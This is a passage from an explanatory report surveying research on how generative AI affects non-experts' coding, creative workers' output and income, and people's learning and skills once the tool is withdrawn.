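A program can work without anyone testing it or thanking Claude for it, so the low figures for verified success don't mean that most sessions failed. The differences between groups are more informative. People outside software did almost as well as software workers, while novices reached verified success only about half as often as everyone else. Most of the benefit of expertise came between the novice and intermediate levels, which fits Autor's hope that AI will let people with some training do more.

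How people divided the work with Claude helps explain this. On average, users made about 70 per cent of the decisions about what to do but only 20 per cent of those about how to do it. The accountant can leave the Python to Claude because her contribution is knowing what the books should look like. Claude typically took 12 actions in response to an expert's instruction, compared with about five for a novice's.

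Novices had particular difficulty when something went wrong. In sessions with clear signs of trouble, such as errors or repeated attempts, novices reached verified success 4 per cent of the time, compared with 15 per cent for experts. Novices also gave up without producing any code in 19 per cent of these sessions, while everyone else did so in 5 to 7 per cent.

Anthropic compared users with different levels of expertise only when they were doing the same kind of work on the same subject in the same month, and the work had a similar estimated value. It also accounted for whether they worked in software. This rules out some alternative explanations, but it doesn't show that expertise caused the success. More knowledgeable people may also be more persistent, or better at explaining themselves in writing.

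Another problem is that the model rates both expertise and success from the same transcript. If Claude misunderstands a competent user's first request and the session becomes confused, the model may rate the user as less expert because the session went badly. Expert users may also ask for more tests, which would leave more evidence of success even if their programs worked no more often. Extra testing can't fully explain the gap, though, because novices also did worse on partial success, which doesn't require firm evidence.

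We also can't tell from the logs how many people gained a new ability. "Other workers" include scientists, some of whom may have programmed for years. People outside software may also choose simpler projects. Anthropic couldn't see whether anyone used the code after the session or whether it had any economic value. It also left out automated uses of Claude Code, which make up a substantial share of activity.

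Success rates rose over the seven months for both software workers and others, but the gap between them stayed at about five points. Anthropic also suggests tracking the effect of expertise. If it shrinks, the models may be starting to supply the judgement that users now bring.

### Doing a colleague's job

*The GenAI Wall Effect* (Vendraminelli, DosSantos and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment at IG Group, a large British online trading company. Employees from other occupations tried to write articles for the company's website. A randomly selected group had help from an AI tool built for the firm, so their work could be compared with what the others managed without it.

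The 78 participants were 12 web analysts (who normally write these articles), 26 marketing specialists and 40 technology specialists, such as software developers (Rand, 2026, *Gen AI Boosts Productivity, But Can't Turn Novices Into Experts*). Each participant planned an article and then wrote it. *Gen AI Won't Make Your Employees Experts* (Harvard Business Review, 2026) gives the average grades on a scale from 1 to 5.

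| | Plan, without AI | Plan, with AI | Article, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web analysts | 3.82 | 4.12 | 3.96 |
| Marketing specialists | 3.04 | 4.18 | 3.92 |
| Technology specialists | 3.02 | 4.05 | about 3.4 |

With AI, all three groups planned articles about equally well, and better than the analysts had without it. The marketers also wrote nearly as well as the analysts, but the technologists' articles scored about 3.4 with or without the tool.

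Rand reports that, across all groups, planning took an average of 23 minutes with AI instead of 63, and writing took 22 minutes instead of 87. A firm that needed a passable article could therefore get one from a developer in much less time, even though AI brought the developer's work no closer to the analysts' standard.

Interviews with the participants suggest why the tool didn't improve the technologists' writing. *Hitting the 'GenAI wall'* (Candelon and Bojinov, 2026), co-written by Iavor Bojinov, one of the researchers, describes how some technologists made the AI's drafts worse. They cut what looked like marketing spin, shortened articles below the length that search engines favour, and removed the lines inviting readers to act. One data scientist, unsure what the tool was doing, "added random stuff" to make the article sound more like marketing.

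Harvard Business Review reports instead that many technologists simply pasted in the AI's suggestions. If bad editing was the main problem, the technologists would have scored higher by leaving the draft alone, and a better AI would help them only if they trusted it. If pasting was the main problem, a better AI would raise their grades directly. Grading the tool's unedited drafts, as Noy and Zhang did with ChatGPT's, would help show which problem mattered more.

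Anthropic's accountant lacks a technical skill but can recognise a correct result. The developers at IG were in a weaker position when they used AI to write marketing articles. The AI could write fluently, but many of them couldn't tell a good article from a bad one. Code is also easier to check, because an agent can run it and see whether it fails, and no such test exists for an article's tone.

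The experiment was small, with only 12 specialist analysts. If half of them had the tool, their average grade with AI is based on six people, so the marketers who appeared to match them could actually be better or worse. The experiment also took place in 2024, and Candelon and Bojinov expect the limit to shift as AI improves.

### Amateurs at home

Most people are amateurs at the work they do at home, such as choosing insurance, planning a trip or helping with algebra. Blank, Schubert and Zhang (2026) studied this kind of work in *The Household Impact of Generative AI*, using browsing records from the home computers of more than 200,000 American households from 2021 to 2024. They classified websites as productive, such as those for education, shopping and job hunting, or as leisure, such as social media and games.

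Households that took up ChatGPT may have been changing their habits anyway, for instance because someone had lost a job. The researchers therefore scored each household by how much of its browsing in 2021, before ChatGPT existed, was on sites that ChatGPT could largely replace. Households with higher scores were more likely to take up ChatGPT later. If browsing changed differently in higher-scoring and lower-scoring households between 2022 and 2024, and nothing else caused the difference, it is an effect of ChatGPT.

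A one-unit increase in the score, which is on a logarithmic scale, raised the chance of having used ChatGPT by 1.9 percentage points and leisure browsing by about 2.9 per cent. If the extra leisure came entirely from the extra ChatGPT users, the effect on each of them must have been much larger:

0.029 ÷ 0.019 ≈ 1.5

This figure is also on a logarithmic scale, and means that using ChatGPT raised leisure browsing to about four and a half times its previous level. Time spent on productive tasks, including time on ChatGPT itself, didn't change.

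The researchers inferred the gain in efficiency from a model of how households divide their time online, and did not observe people finishing their chores sooner. They used rainfall, which changes how long people spend online, to estimate how households normally split extra browsing time between leisure and productive tasks. They then calculated that productive tasks would have to be 76 to 176 per cent more efficient to explain how people spent their time online after taking up ChatGPT. At that rate, a task that once took an hour would take between 22 and 34 minutes.

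These estimates need caution. Dividing by a number as small as 0.019 magnifies any error, so if something other than ChatGPT caused one percentage point of the 2.9 per cent rise in leisure, the estimated effect would fall by a third. Schooling could be such a factor, because many of the sites that ChatGPT can replace are for students. A household with a teenager studying at home in 2021 might well have had more free time by 2024 anyway. The researchers reduce this risk by comparing households of similar age and income in the same area and accounting for the kinds of sites they visited. The records also leave out phones, so some of the extra leisure may have moved from phones to other devices.

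If the estimates are roughly right, ChatGPT gave people more freedom over their time, though not necessarily new abilities. Blank told SIEPR, Stanford's economic policy institute, that people didn't seem to be using the extra time to learn new skills. But ChatGPT users mostly used it during productive tasks, judging by the sites they visited just before and after.

Some households also benefited more than others. The table shows the share of each group that had ever used ChatGPT on a home computer.

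| | End of 2023 | End of 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| High income | 12.0% | 20.3% |
| Low income | 7.1% | 13.3% |
| Young | 14.1% | 24.1% |
| Old | 6.3% | 10.6% |

Blank and colleagues describe a widening divide. The gap in use grew from 4.9 to 7.0 percentage points by income and from 7.8 to 13.5 points by age. But use grew proportionally faster among low-income households, so the ratio of high-income to low-income use fell from about 1.7 to 1.5. The ratio by age hardly changed.

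### More software, but not more use

If AI lets more people make software, does anyone use what they make? *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. It compared developers who started using AI tools with similarly active developers a year earlier, when fewer people had them.

The three kinds of tools were autocomplete, which suggests code as the developer types; agents that work alongside the developer; and agents that complete a task alone. The table shows the estimated output of a developer who adopted all three, as a multiple of their output before adopting them.

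| Stage of production | Output with AI tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

The often-quoted 180 per cent rise in coding activity refers to commits, while releases rose by only 30 per cent. AI's wordier style may explain part of the large increase in lines of code, but it can't explain why commits rose so much more than releases.

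Developers may take up a new tool when they are about to be busy anyway, which would exaggerate its estimated effect. To check for this, Demirer and colleagues applied the same method to two non-AI tools. One had no lasting effect on commits, and the other raised them by 23 per cent, far less than the AI agents did.

The least active developers gained most in percentage terms. After adopting AI agents that work alongside them, the least active quarter made 217 per cent more commits, compared with 62 per cent more for the most active quarter. But the least active quarter started from 0.4 commits a week, so they gained only about one extra commit a week. The most active quarter started from 20.7 and gained about 13.

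Demirer and colleagues explain the shrinking gains with a model in which each stage combines the output of the stage before with human effort, such as reviewing code. If output at one stage rises to *A* times its old level and human effort at the next stage stays the same, output at that next stage rises to:

[0.75 × *A*⁻³ + 0.25]^(−1/3)

The 0.75 measures how much each stage depends on the one before it. The exponents reflect how poorly extra code substitutes for human effort. Both come from fitting the model to the results for autocomplete, which multiplied lines of code by 3.28. With *A* = 3.28, the formula gives 1.54 for files, close to the measured 1.51. Repeating the calculation for each later stage gives a rise in releases of about 9 per cent, compared with a measured 10 per cent.

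If *A* grows without limit, *A*⁻³ falls to zero and the formula gives 0.25^(−1/3), or about 1.59. Even unlimited code would therefore raise output at the next stage by only 59 per cent, unless people also reviewed more or needed to review less. Agents that can also do the later stages would raise this limit. The measured gains from agents were larger at several stages than we would expect from the pattern for autocomplete.

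All these developers were already active on GitHub, so the results provide little evidence about beginners. Demirer and colleagues also left out Replit and Lovable, two tools aimed mainly at people who don't program. But their app store data include anyone who publishes an app.

Before the coding agents of 2025, Apple's App Store gained between 30,000 and 50,000 new apps a month. In April 2026 it gained about 100,000. New extensions for the Chrome browser more than doubled from their 2023 level, and new apps on Google's Play Store recovered somewhat after a long decline. Yet each month's new releases didn't get more total use in their first three months, measured by ratings on Apple's store and downloads on the other two. On Apple's store, the share of new apps with fewer than ten ratings after three months grew from about 79 to 86 per cent.

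Many of the new apps may not be very good. Or they may be as good as earlier ones but compete for the same limited attention, so each new app makes it harder for the others to find users. Demirer and colleagues can't tell which explanation is right. Their data also cover barely a year of coding agents, so some apps may still find an audience.

Downloads are also a poor measure of software that people make for themselves. The accountant's script may save her a day every month without appearing in an app store. Demirer and colleagues' data also exclude software that companies build for internal use.

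## Writers, artists and other creators

Creators need to make something audiences don't already have, and they need audiences to notice it. A short story is less valuable if a thousand other writers have written the same one, whereas an accountant's bookkeeping script is just as useful however many other accountants have written it. So a tool that makes each creator faster or better could leave creators worse off as a group.

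### Better stories that resemble one another

In *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*, Doshi and Hauser (2024) gave some writers story ideas from a language model and had others work alone. Readers rated the stories with AI ideas as more creative and more enjoyable, and the least creative writers gained most. But those stories were more similar to one another than the stories people wrote without AI. In the final data, 600 readers gave 3,519 evaluations of 293 stories. Each reader rated at most six stories, so they had little chance to notice the similarity.

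Other kinds of work show the same pattern. *Individual Gain, Collective Loss*, a 2026 paper, cites three studies by Moon, Green and Kushlev in which human-written essays added two to eight times as much variety to a collection as essays by GPT-4. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) describes research by Riedl and Bogert on 52,000 chess players. AI analysis improved their play, but their opening moves became more similar.

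AI can help every writer improve while making their stories less varied as a group. Suppose a magazine asks 100 writers for a story set in a lighthouse. Without AI, each writer is equally likely to choose any of 50 plots, so two writers pick the same one 2 per cent of the time. Now suppose an AI tool offers everyone the same five of those plots, and these are better than most writers' own choices. If writers choose from the five at random, two of them will match 20 per cent of the time.

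| Writers using the tool | Chance that two stories share a plot |
|---|---|
| None | 2% |
| Half | 6.5% |
| All | 20% |

*Echoes in AI* (2025) cites a study which found that individual people using a language model came up with ideas as varied as those of people who didn't use one, but the ideas varied much less across the group. A writer who sees five different suggestions can't tell that everyone else sees them too.

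Doshi and Hauser call the result a social dilemma, in which choices that make sense for each person leave the group worse off. University of Exeter's *AI found to boost individual creativity* points out that writers who learn that AI improves their ratings have a reason to use it more. In the lighthouse example, a writer who gives up the tool is left with a weaker plot, while readers get most of the benefit of greater variety. But once all her rivals use it, going without cuts her chance of matching any one of them from 20 per cent to 2. If the magazine pays enough for originality, she may be better off without the tool, even with a weaker plot.

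### Revision, rewards and different tools

Later experiments suggest the similarity depends on how people use AI. In *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI* (2026), most participants with AI started from very similar drafts, but their stories grew steadily more varied as they worked. Two groups with different incentives began to diverge after about 12 minutes, when enough people had moved from requesting drafts to editing them. This suggests the incentives affected what people did with the AI's text more than what the AI first gave them.

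People's stories can also become more alike when they revise them without AI. *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?* (2026) compared stories that people wrote and revised with stories that AI wrote and revised. The human stories covered a wider range, but over two revisions their diversity score fell by 0.11, while the AI stories' score rose by 0.024. In *The Dynamics of Collective Creativity in Human-AI Hybrid Societies* (2025), networks of people, AI models or both wrote stories over repeated rounds. The AI-only network's stories were the most varied at first but lost some of that variety, and by the end the mixed network's stories were the most varied.

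The two experiments had conflicting results on whether AI stories start out more or less varied than human ones. That fits a criticism in *Dynamics of Collective Diversity in Human-AI Co-Creation for Creative Tasks* (2026) that existing studies cover only a few fixed combinations of AI agents, tasks and users.

A more direct remedy is to give writers different assistants. *Diverse AI Personas Can Mitigate the Homogenization Effect in Human-AI Collaborative Ideation* (2025) extended Doshi and Hauser's experiment by having ten AI personas produce 300 varied plots for writers to draw on. It concludes that the loss of variety may come from giving everyone the same AI setup rather than from a limit of the technology. In the lighthouse example, ten personas with five different plots each would restore all 50 plots, and the chance of a match would return to 2 per cent if writers spread themselves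 evenly among the personas. But someone has to set up the personas, and writers who are happy with the standard chatbot have little reason to do so.

### Artists who adopt AI and artists who don't

Zhou and Lee's *Generative artificial intelligence, human creativity, and art* (2024) analysed more than 4 million artworks by over 50,000 people. According to Boston University's *Generative AI, Human Creativity and Art*, the output of artists who adopted image generators such as Midjourney doubled in the first month, then settled at about 25 per cent above its old level. Ratings of their work rose by up to 50 per cent over time. The most original subjects in their images became more original, but the average image became less original.

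*Who expands the human creative frontier with generative AI*, a follow-up by Zhou, Lee and Gu, compared artists who used AI with similar artists who did not. At first, a small group of AI users contributed more novel images in total because they produced so many more images. But a smaller share of their images was novel. For example, an artist who used to post 20 images a month, four of them novel, might now post 40, six of them novel. Viewers would get two more novel images but have to look past 34 others instead of 16.

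Artists in both studies chose whether to adopt AI, so some of the difference may reflect the kind of artist who tries new tools. *Expertise elevates AI usage* (2025) compared professional artists with laypeople in an experiment and found that skill also matters.

Artists who don't adopt AI can still lose viewers to it. Kim, Jin and Lee (2026), in *Does Generative AI Crowd Out Human Creators?*, studied Pixiv, a site for anime- and manga-style art, before and after the launch of a prominent image generator. They focused on the majority of existing artists, who did not adopt AI as a main tool. After the launch, illustrators posted significantly less, and viewers bookmarked their work less often. Those who drew characters from franchises that attracted many AI images, such as Pokémon, reduced their posting the most.

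Illustrators more exposed to AI also began to avoid tags popular for AI images and to draw characters from more franchises. AI may therefore have pushed some artists to vary their work, though to avoid losing their audience.

Comic artists were less affected, which Kim and colleagues attribute to the need for a consistent style across panels. That protection may not last. According to *Quase metade dos ilustradores britânicos, incluindo quadrinistas, já perdeu trabalho* (Corrêa de Brito, 2026), British comic artists were also losing work to AI by late 2026. Some clients hired them to redraw or refine AI images.

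### Time saved and money earned

Anthropic (2025) used an AI interviewer to question 125 creative professionals, nearly half of them writers, about their use of AI. Of these, 97 per cent said AI saved them time and 68 per cent said it improved their work. One web writer went from 2,000 polished words a day to more than 5,000, and a photographer cut the wait for edited pictures from 12 weeks to about three. Anthropic recruited the participants through online piecework platforms, whose users may be more comfortable with new software than other creators are.

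Saving time doesn't necessarily mean earning more. If a client pays $200 for 2,000 words, the web writer can earn $500 a day only by finding buyers for the other 3,000 words at the same rate. May (2026), in *Creatives use AI daily, but few are earning more from it*, reports a survey of 1,033 creatives by Envato, which sells AI tools and stock material. Although 58 per cent used AI every day, only one in four reported any financial benefit. Envato sponsored the article and would benefit from a higher figure, which makes this low one more credible.

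More than half of the AI users in that survey had used it on important client work without telling the client. This may help them keep the benefit, because a client who doesn't know a job now takes half as long has less reason to ask for a discount. But The Decoder's *One in ten Japanese creatives loses income to generative AI* describes clients who demanded lower fees and shorter deadlines, often while requiring creators to use AI.

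A creative director told Anthropic's interviewer that "my gain is another creative's loss". A product photographer who used to charge the director $2,000 a day no longer gets the work.

The Association of Illustrators, a British professional body, surveyed 549 illustrators in 2026. The Chinese newspaper 新京报's *AI冲击插画行业，英国近半数受访者曾因此失去工作机会* (2026) reports that 46 per cent had lost work because a client chose AI, up from 32 per cent in 2025. Of those who could estimate their loss, four in ten put it at £5,000 or more over the past year. Of all respondents, 31 per cent had faced pressure to lower their fees, and 36 per cent had been asked to copy, alter or redraw AI images.

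More than half of the illustrators also earned less from illustration than the year before. But the association warns against blaming all of that on AI, since the economy is weak and clients have been cutting creative budgets for years. Illustrators with a grievance may have been more likely to respond to the survey.

Losing commissions to AI doesn't always mean earning less overall. Videomaker's *Survey shows that 58% of photographers have lost commissioned work* reports that 58 per cent of about 600 members of the Association of Photographers had lost work to AI, the same share as a year earlier. But respondents' income rose by 10 per cent over the year, according to PetaPixel's *58% of Photographers Have Lost Work to Generative AI* (2026).

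The photographers' average reported loss rose from £14,400 to £34,900, but the later average may be based on very few people. PetaPixel reports 2026 losses of $1.4 million in total and $48,000 per person, which would mean that only about 29 photographers gave a figure.

Japanese surveys that asked directly about income found smaller shares of creators affected. In spring 2026, 22 per cent of about 300 visual creators said AI had reduced their income, according to Asia Business Daily's *AI Impact*. The Decoder reports about 12 per cent from a different survey.

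Novelists can lose income to AI even if no AI novel outsells theirs. The University of Cambridge's *Half of UK novelists believe AI is likely to replace their work* reports a survey of 258 published novelists in early 2025. A third used AI, mostly for tasks such as looking up information, and 39 per cent said AI had already reduced their income. Most authors can't live on novels alone, and Clementine Collett, who ran the survey, says the copywriting and translation that support many of them are "rapidly drying up". Some novelists had also found books on Amazon under their names that they hadn't written.

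### What employment records show

National statistics are less alarming than the surveys, at least up to 2024. Makridis compared American artistic occupations in *AI Is Changing Creative Work, but the Arts Aren't Disappearing* by the share of their tasks that language models could do or assist with. The share was about 70 per cent for composers and music directors, and 4 per cent for dancers. Earnings in the more exposed occupations did not fall relative to the others. But artists in exposed occupations worked more hours from 2022, so steady or slightly higher earnings may not mean better hourly pay.

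The exposure measure is a poor guide to what has happened to illustrators because it covers language models, and illustrators compete mainly with image generators. An average for a whole occupation can also hide work shifting from artists who refuse AI to those who use it.

More recent job figures look worse. *AI and the Fall? of the Creative Class* (Politano, 2026) reports that American creative industries lost more than 200,000 jobs in four years, about 50,000 of them in the last year. Film and television lost nearly a third of their jobs. Politano thinks the best evidence that AI played a part is that every kind of digital media lost jobs while live entertainment kept growing. But studios were also merging and moving production abroad, and audiences were turning to social media. These changes would produce the same contrast.

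Adobe's *The Future of Creative Work* reports that American job postings for creative professionals rose by 8 per cent between September 2025 and April 2026. Postings count only openings, so they can rise while total employment falls. Adobe also sells creative software with AI features.

### Consent and payment for training material

An illustrator's drawings may help train the model that later replaces her on a job, and she gets no share of the savings. In the Cambridge survey, 59 per cent of novelists said they knew that AI companies had trained models on their work without permission or payment. Among illustrators, 98 per cent said companies should need permission.

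The British government proposed letting AI companies use published text unless the author objected. About 93 per cent of the novelists surveyed said they would probably or definitely object. But withdrawing one author's books has almost no effect on a model trained on millions, so a single novelist has little bargaining power. Nearly half of the novelists wanted a writers' union or similar body to negotiate licences for everyone.

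Paying creators for the use of their work would share the gains more widely, but it might not replace lost commissions. Suppose AI companies paid £50 million a year into a fund for 500,000 writers and artists. Split equally, the fund would give each of them £100 a year, far less than the £5,000 or more that many illustrators say they have lost. Paying people according to how much of their work is used would favour those with large back catalogues over newcomers. The biggest AI companies might also find licence fees easier to afford than smaller rivals would, which would weaken the competition that Naam expects to pass the benefits on to users.

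The music industry shows that creators can win in court and still lose income. Politano recounts how Metallica and the record companies forced the file-sharing service Napster into bankruptcy, but piracy continued and the price of recorded music collapsed. A month's access to almost all recorded music now costs what one album did in 2000. Musicians came to rely more on concerts, but illustrators who lose commissions have no obvious equivalent.

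## What people can do once the tool is taken away

A common defence of AI tools is that people nearly always have access to them, so only what people can do with the tools matters. People already depend on calculators, cars and satellite navigation in this way. Someone who sells their car can no longer cover 30 miles in an hour, but few people would say the car had weakened them.

Critics answer that users need some skill of their own to notice when the tool is wrong. Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024) make this argument about chatbots in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*. In an earlier version, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, they add that chatbots handle a far wider range of intellectual tasks than calculators and make many more mistakes. They also cite America's aviation regulator, which advised pilots to use the autopilot less so that they could still fly when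 it failed.

Skilled people also have bargaining power that a beginner with the Automator lacks, because they can threaten to take their skill to another employer. And some skills are needed to learn others. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, point out that a calculator can do fractions, but someone who never understands fractions can't go on to algebra.

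How much harm comes from relying on AI depends on what is at stake when it is unavailable. Suppose an analyst who learned the job first gets 90 tasks in 100 right with AI and 60 without it, while a colleague who leaned on AI from the start gets 90 and 40. If AI is unavailable for 5 per cent of tasks, the first gets an average of 88.5 in 100 right and the second 87.5. Their employer would hardly notice the difference in expense reports, but would notice it very quickly if the 5 per cent were emergencies, as with the autopilot.

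### Practice with answers on request

Bastani and colleagues studied nearly a thousand pupils at a Turkish high school in autumn 2023. In each of four 90-minute sessions, a teacher reviewed a maths topic, the pupils practised on set problems, and then they sat an exam on similar problems without help. The school had placed pupils in classes at random, and the researchers assigned whole classes to practise with books and notes alone, with a plain GPT-4 chatbot, or with a version built to tutor.

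The table adds each chatbot's estimated effect to the average score of pupils who had none.

| | Practice | Exam, without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Books and notes only | 28.4% | 32.1% |
| Plain chatbot | 42.1% | 26.7% |
| Tutoring chatbot | 64.5% | 31.7% |

The plain chatbot raised practice scores by 48 per cent and lowered exam scores by 17 per cent. The tutoring version more than doubled practice scores but had no detectable effect on exam scores. Both chatbots narrowed the spread of grades during practice but not in the exam. Similarly, the gap between education groups in Argentina largely returned once the tool was taken away. Pupils with the plain chatbot did not realise they had learned less, and those with the tutoring version mistakenly thought they had done better in the exam.

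The tutoring version was instructed to ask for the pupil's own work first and never to give the full solution. It also had the correct solutions and teachers' notes on common mistakes, while the plain version answered correctly only about half the time. The plain version's errors don't seem to have taught pupils wrong methods. When its reasoning on a practice problem was often wrong, pupils did worse on that problem but not noticeably worse on the matching exam problem. Bastani and colleagues conclude that pupils were mostly copying. The pupils' messages fit this conclusion, since the most common request was simply for the answer.

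Liu and colleagues gave their GPT-5-based assistant the solution to every problem to prevent wrong answers. They recruited 1,222 American adults online for three randomised experiments lasting about 15 minutes each. One group worked with the assistant, lost it without warning, and then faced three more problems. The other group never had the assistant.

| Last three problems | Solved: after AI / never had AI | Skipped: after AI / never had AI |
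|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first experiment | 57% / 74% | 20% / 11% |
| Fractions, second experiment | 71% / 77% | 10% / 7% |
| Reading comprehension | 76% / 89% | 8% / 1% |

The first experiment probably overstates the harm. Liu and colleagues dropped anyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, and weak participants with AI could pass that filter by copying its answers. When they instead filtered people by a pretest taken without AI, the gap in problems solved shrank from 17 points to 6, and the difference in skipping could have been due to chance.

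Pay also didn't depend on the answers, so some people may have skipped questions just because they were unwilling to do for themselves what the AI had been doing for them ten minutes earlier. Liu and colleagues suggest that instant answers change people's sense of how long a task should take, so that ordinary effort starts to feel excessive. Low stakes can't explain the Turkish result, though, because those exams counted towards pupils' grades.

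### Programmers learning a new library

Adults learning on the job face a similar choice between finishing the task and understanding it. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, recruited 52 programmers who regularly used Python but had never used Trio, a library of ready-made code for running several operations at once. They had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio. A randomly chosen half had an assistant built on GPT-4o that could write the full solution on request. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

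Anthropic's *How AI assistance impacts the formation of coding skills* (2026) reports that the group with AI scored 50 per cent on average and the group without it 67 per cent. The paper also gives the difference as 4.15 points out of 27, which is closer to 15 percentage points. The group with AI finished about two minutes faster, a difference that could easily be chance. Anthropic supported the research and sells a coding assistant, so it had no commercial reason to want this result.

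Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted the AI users by what they did.

| How they used AI | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had AI write all the code | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Began with questions, then handed over the work | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Had AI repeatedly find and fix errors | 4 | 31 min | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
| Asked for code together with explanations | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
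| Had AI write code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 min | 86% |

People who asked the assistant only about concepts did about as well as those without AI. Those who kept sending errors back to it were the slowest and learned the least. These groups are tiny and people sorted themselves into them, so the table is mainly useful as a source of hypotheses.

The randomised groups differed most on questions about finding faults in code. Programmers without AI ran into more errors and had to fix them alone, which is probably how they got better at finding faults. People need the same skill to check code written by AI.

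### Why effort matters

To solve 5/6 − 1/3, one of Liu and colleagues' easier problems, a learner has to notice that the denominators differ, turn 1/3 into 2/6, and subtract to get 3/6, or 1/2. If she asks a chatbot for the answer, she will have to make those decisions for the first time on the test. She could instead try the problem first. If she subtracts the tops and the bottoms separately and gets 4/3, she can ask why that is wrong and get an explanation of a mistake she actually makes.

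People's reports of how they used the assistant fit this account. In the second fractions experiment, those who mainly asked for answers later solved 65 per cent of the problems. Those who asked for hints or clarification solved 76 per cent, about the same as people who never had AI. But those who had the assistant and said they didn't use it solved 89 per cent. The assistant can't have taught them anything, so they were presumably abler or more determined to begin with, even though the pretest showed no clear difference. The people who asked for hints could also have been abler or more determined from the start.

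AI can also leave people knowing more. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, gave 211 American undergraduates up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic, such as carbon capture, and write an essay on it. On an unaided test straight afterwards, students who had been allowed to use AI scored 7.2 points higher than the rest, who averaged 56.3 per cent. A week later they were still 3.9 points ahead, and they wrote better unaided essays than the rest.

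Most of the AI users had worked with the chatbot, often by asking it to explain concepts. Only 9 per cent had it do the work for them. Those students handed in better essays at first, but their advantage had gone by the second essay. There were only about seven of them, so the contrast is weak evidence.

Fixed study time may explain why these students gained when others lost. Their session lasted 35 minutes regardless, so AI couldn't shorten their studying, and they spent more of the session reading and less of it writing. In a July version of the paper, Contractor and Reyes compared their result with 22 estimates from 13 other randomised experiments. The average effect was a gain of 0.18 SD, while the plain chatbot in Turkey produced a loss of 0.19 SD. Losses often came where AI could do the practice for the learner, and gains often came from tools designed to coach. For example, the Harvard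 physics tutor described in KQED's *An AI Tutor Helped Harvard Students Learn More Physics in Less Time* revealed one step at a time and encouraged students to try it themselves first.

### Months of homework

Outside an experiment, students can use AI to finish early. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (Cosyn and Kurd-Misto, 2026) used ten years of records from ALEKS, an online learning system. In the eleven quarters after ChatGPT's release, the time spent on word problems, which are easy to paste into a chatbot, fell by 26.9 per cent among college students and 31.3 per cent among high-school pupils. It didn't change among ten- and eleven-year-olds. A general loss of interest in mathematics is an unlikely explanation, because the study compared these problems with interactive graph problems, which are harder to hand to a chatbot.

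*The Generative AI Learning Penalty* (Strömberg, Lei and Wu, 2026), the longest study of AI use and exam results, followed 26,811 pupils in one Chinese county for up to 30 months. It compared changes in scores after pupils took up AI with changes among pupils who never did. Six months after adoption, homework scores were 18 per cent higher and an assignment took 45 minutes instead of 64, but scores in monthly closed-book exams were 20 per cent lower. Losses in entrance exams took about two years to reach their full size, which was 24 per cent for high school and 18 per cent for college.

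About four in five AI users did their homework faster than the quickest non-users, and this group accounted for most of the loss in exam performance. Users who spent as long on homework as non-users also did about as well in exams.

Such a large effect deserves some suspicion. Monthly scores fell by 1.4 standard deviations, which would put an average pupil below nine-tenths of the group if scores followed a bell curve. Strömberg and colleagues explain that averaging across subjects shrinks the standard deviation, which makes the effect look larger, and that the effect is about half as large by the more usual measure. That is still several times the loss in Turkey. Nobody assigned these pupils to use AI, so it may not explain the whole fall. A teenager who is losing interest in school may start copying homework and do worse for both reasons. The estimated loss after five months of use shrank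 from about 25 per cent in early 2023 to 16 per cent by June 2025, so pupils or teachers may be adapting.

*Does AI Help or Hurt Learning?* (Franco, Irmert and Isaksson, 2026) found no overall change in exam performance, although AI crowded out other ways of studying. Students who pasted practice questions into the chatbot attempted more of them and did worse in the final exam. The benefits went mainly to students who were already ahead.

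### Beginners and experts

Using AI may keep beginners from acquiring a skill and may cause experts to lose one. Tests given minutes after people first use a tool provide little evidence about experts losing skills, which happens much more slowly.

The best-known evidence of experts losing skill comes from endoscopists, doctors who look for growths in the bowel. After their clinics introduced AI, they found growths in 22.4 per cent of procedures done without it, down from 28.4 per cent before. But *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) cautions that the study covered only 19 doctors, the patients before and after differed, and two other measures of detection didn't clearly decline. *From Future of Work to Future of Workers* (2026), a workplace study of radiotherapy planning, found signs of fading manual skill about six months after AI arrived, though this finding is based on interviews and an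 informal exercise with a couple of staff.

Experts may also be better able to learn from AI. Contractor and Reyes cite a 2026 study by Autor and colleagues in which using an AI drafting assistant improved the work that senior patent lawyers later did without it, but not the work of junior lawyers. Senior lawyers can probably see why a suggested phrase is better than their own.

General experience may not prevent these losses. In Shen and Tamkin's experiment, even programmers with seven or more years of experience scored lower if they had used AI, since they were new to Trio. In China, younger pupils lost more than older ones, but high achievers lost more than low achievers, perhaps because high achievers had been getting more out of their homework. In a research review, Microsoft (2025) advises teachers to withhold AI until students have mastered the basics of a subject.

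### Who trains the next experts

Beginners at work often learn by doing simple tasks that someone will pay for, and those tasks are among the easiest to hand to AI. Suppose a law firm pays a trainee $70,000 a year for two years while she drafts routine contracts worth $60,000 a year. Training her costs the firm $20,000 in all. Once qualified, she earns the firm $30,000 a year more than it pays her, so it recovers the cost within a year.

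Now AI can draft the same contracts for $5,000 a year. The trainee's drafting saves the firm only that much, so training her costs $130,000, and she must stay more than four years for the firm to get its money back. If lawyers usually leave after three, the firm does better to hire lawyers its rivals have trained. But its rivals can make the same calculation, and if they all stop training, there is nobody to hire. The firm would still need experienced lawyers to check the AI's drafts, and it would be short of them some years after the savings began.

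AI could also make training cheaper. If a good AI tutor qualified the trainee in one year instead of two, the cost would fall to $65,000 and the firm would recover it in a little over two years. But she would have to spend that year working through contracts herself, including ones the AI could finish in seconds, and the firm would have to pay her for work it didn't need her to do.

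## Who uses AI, and who says it helps

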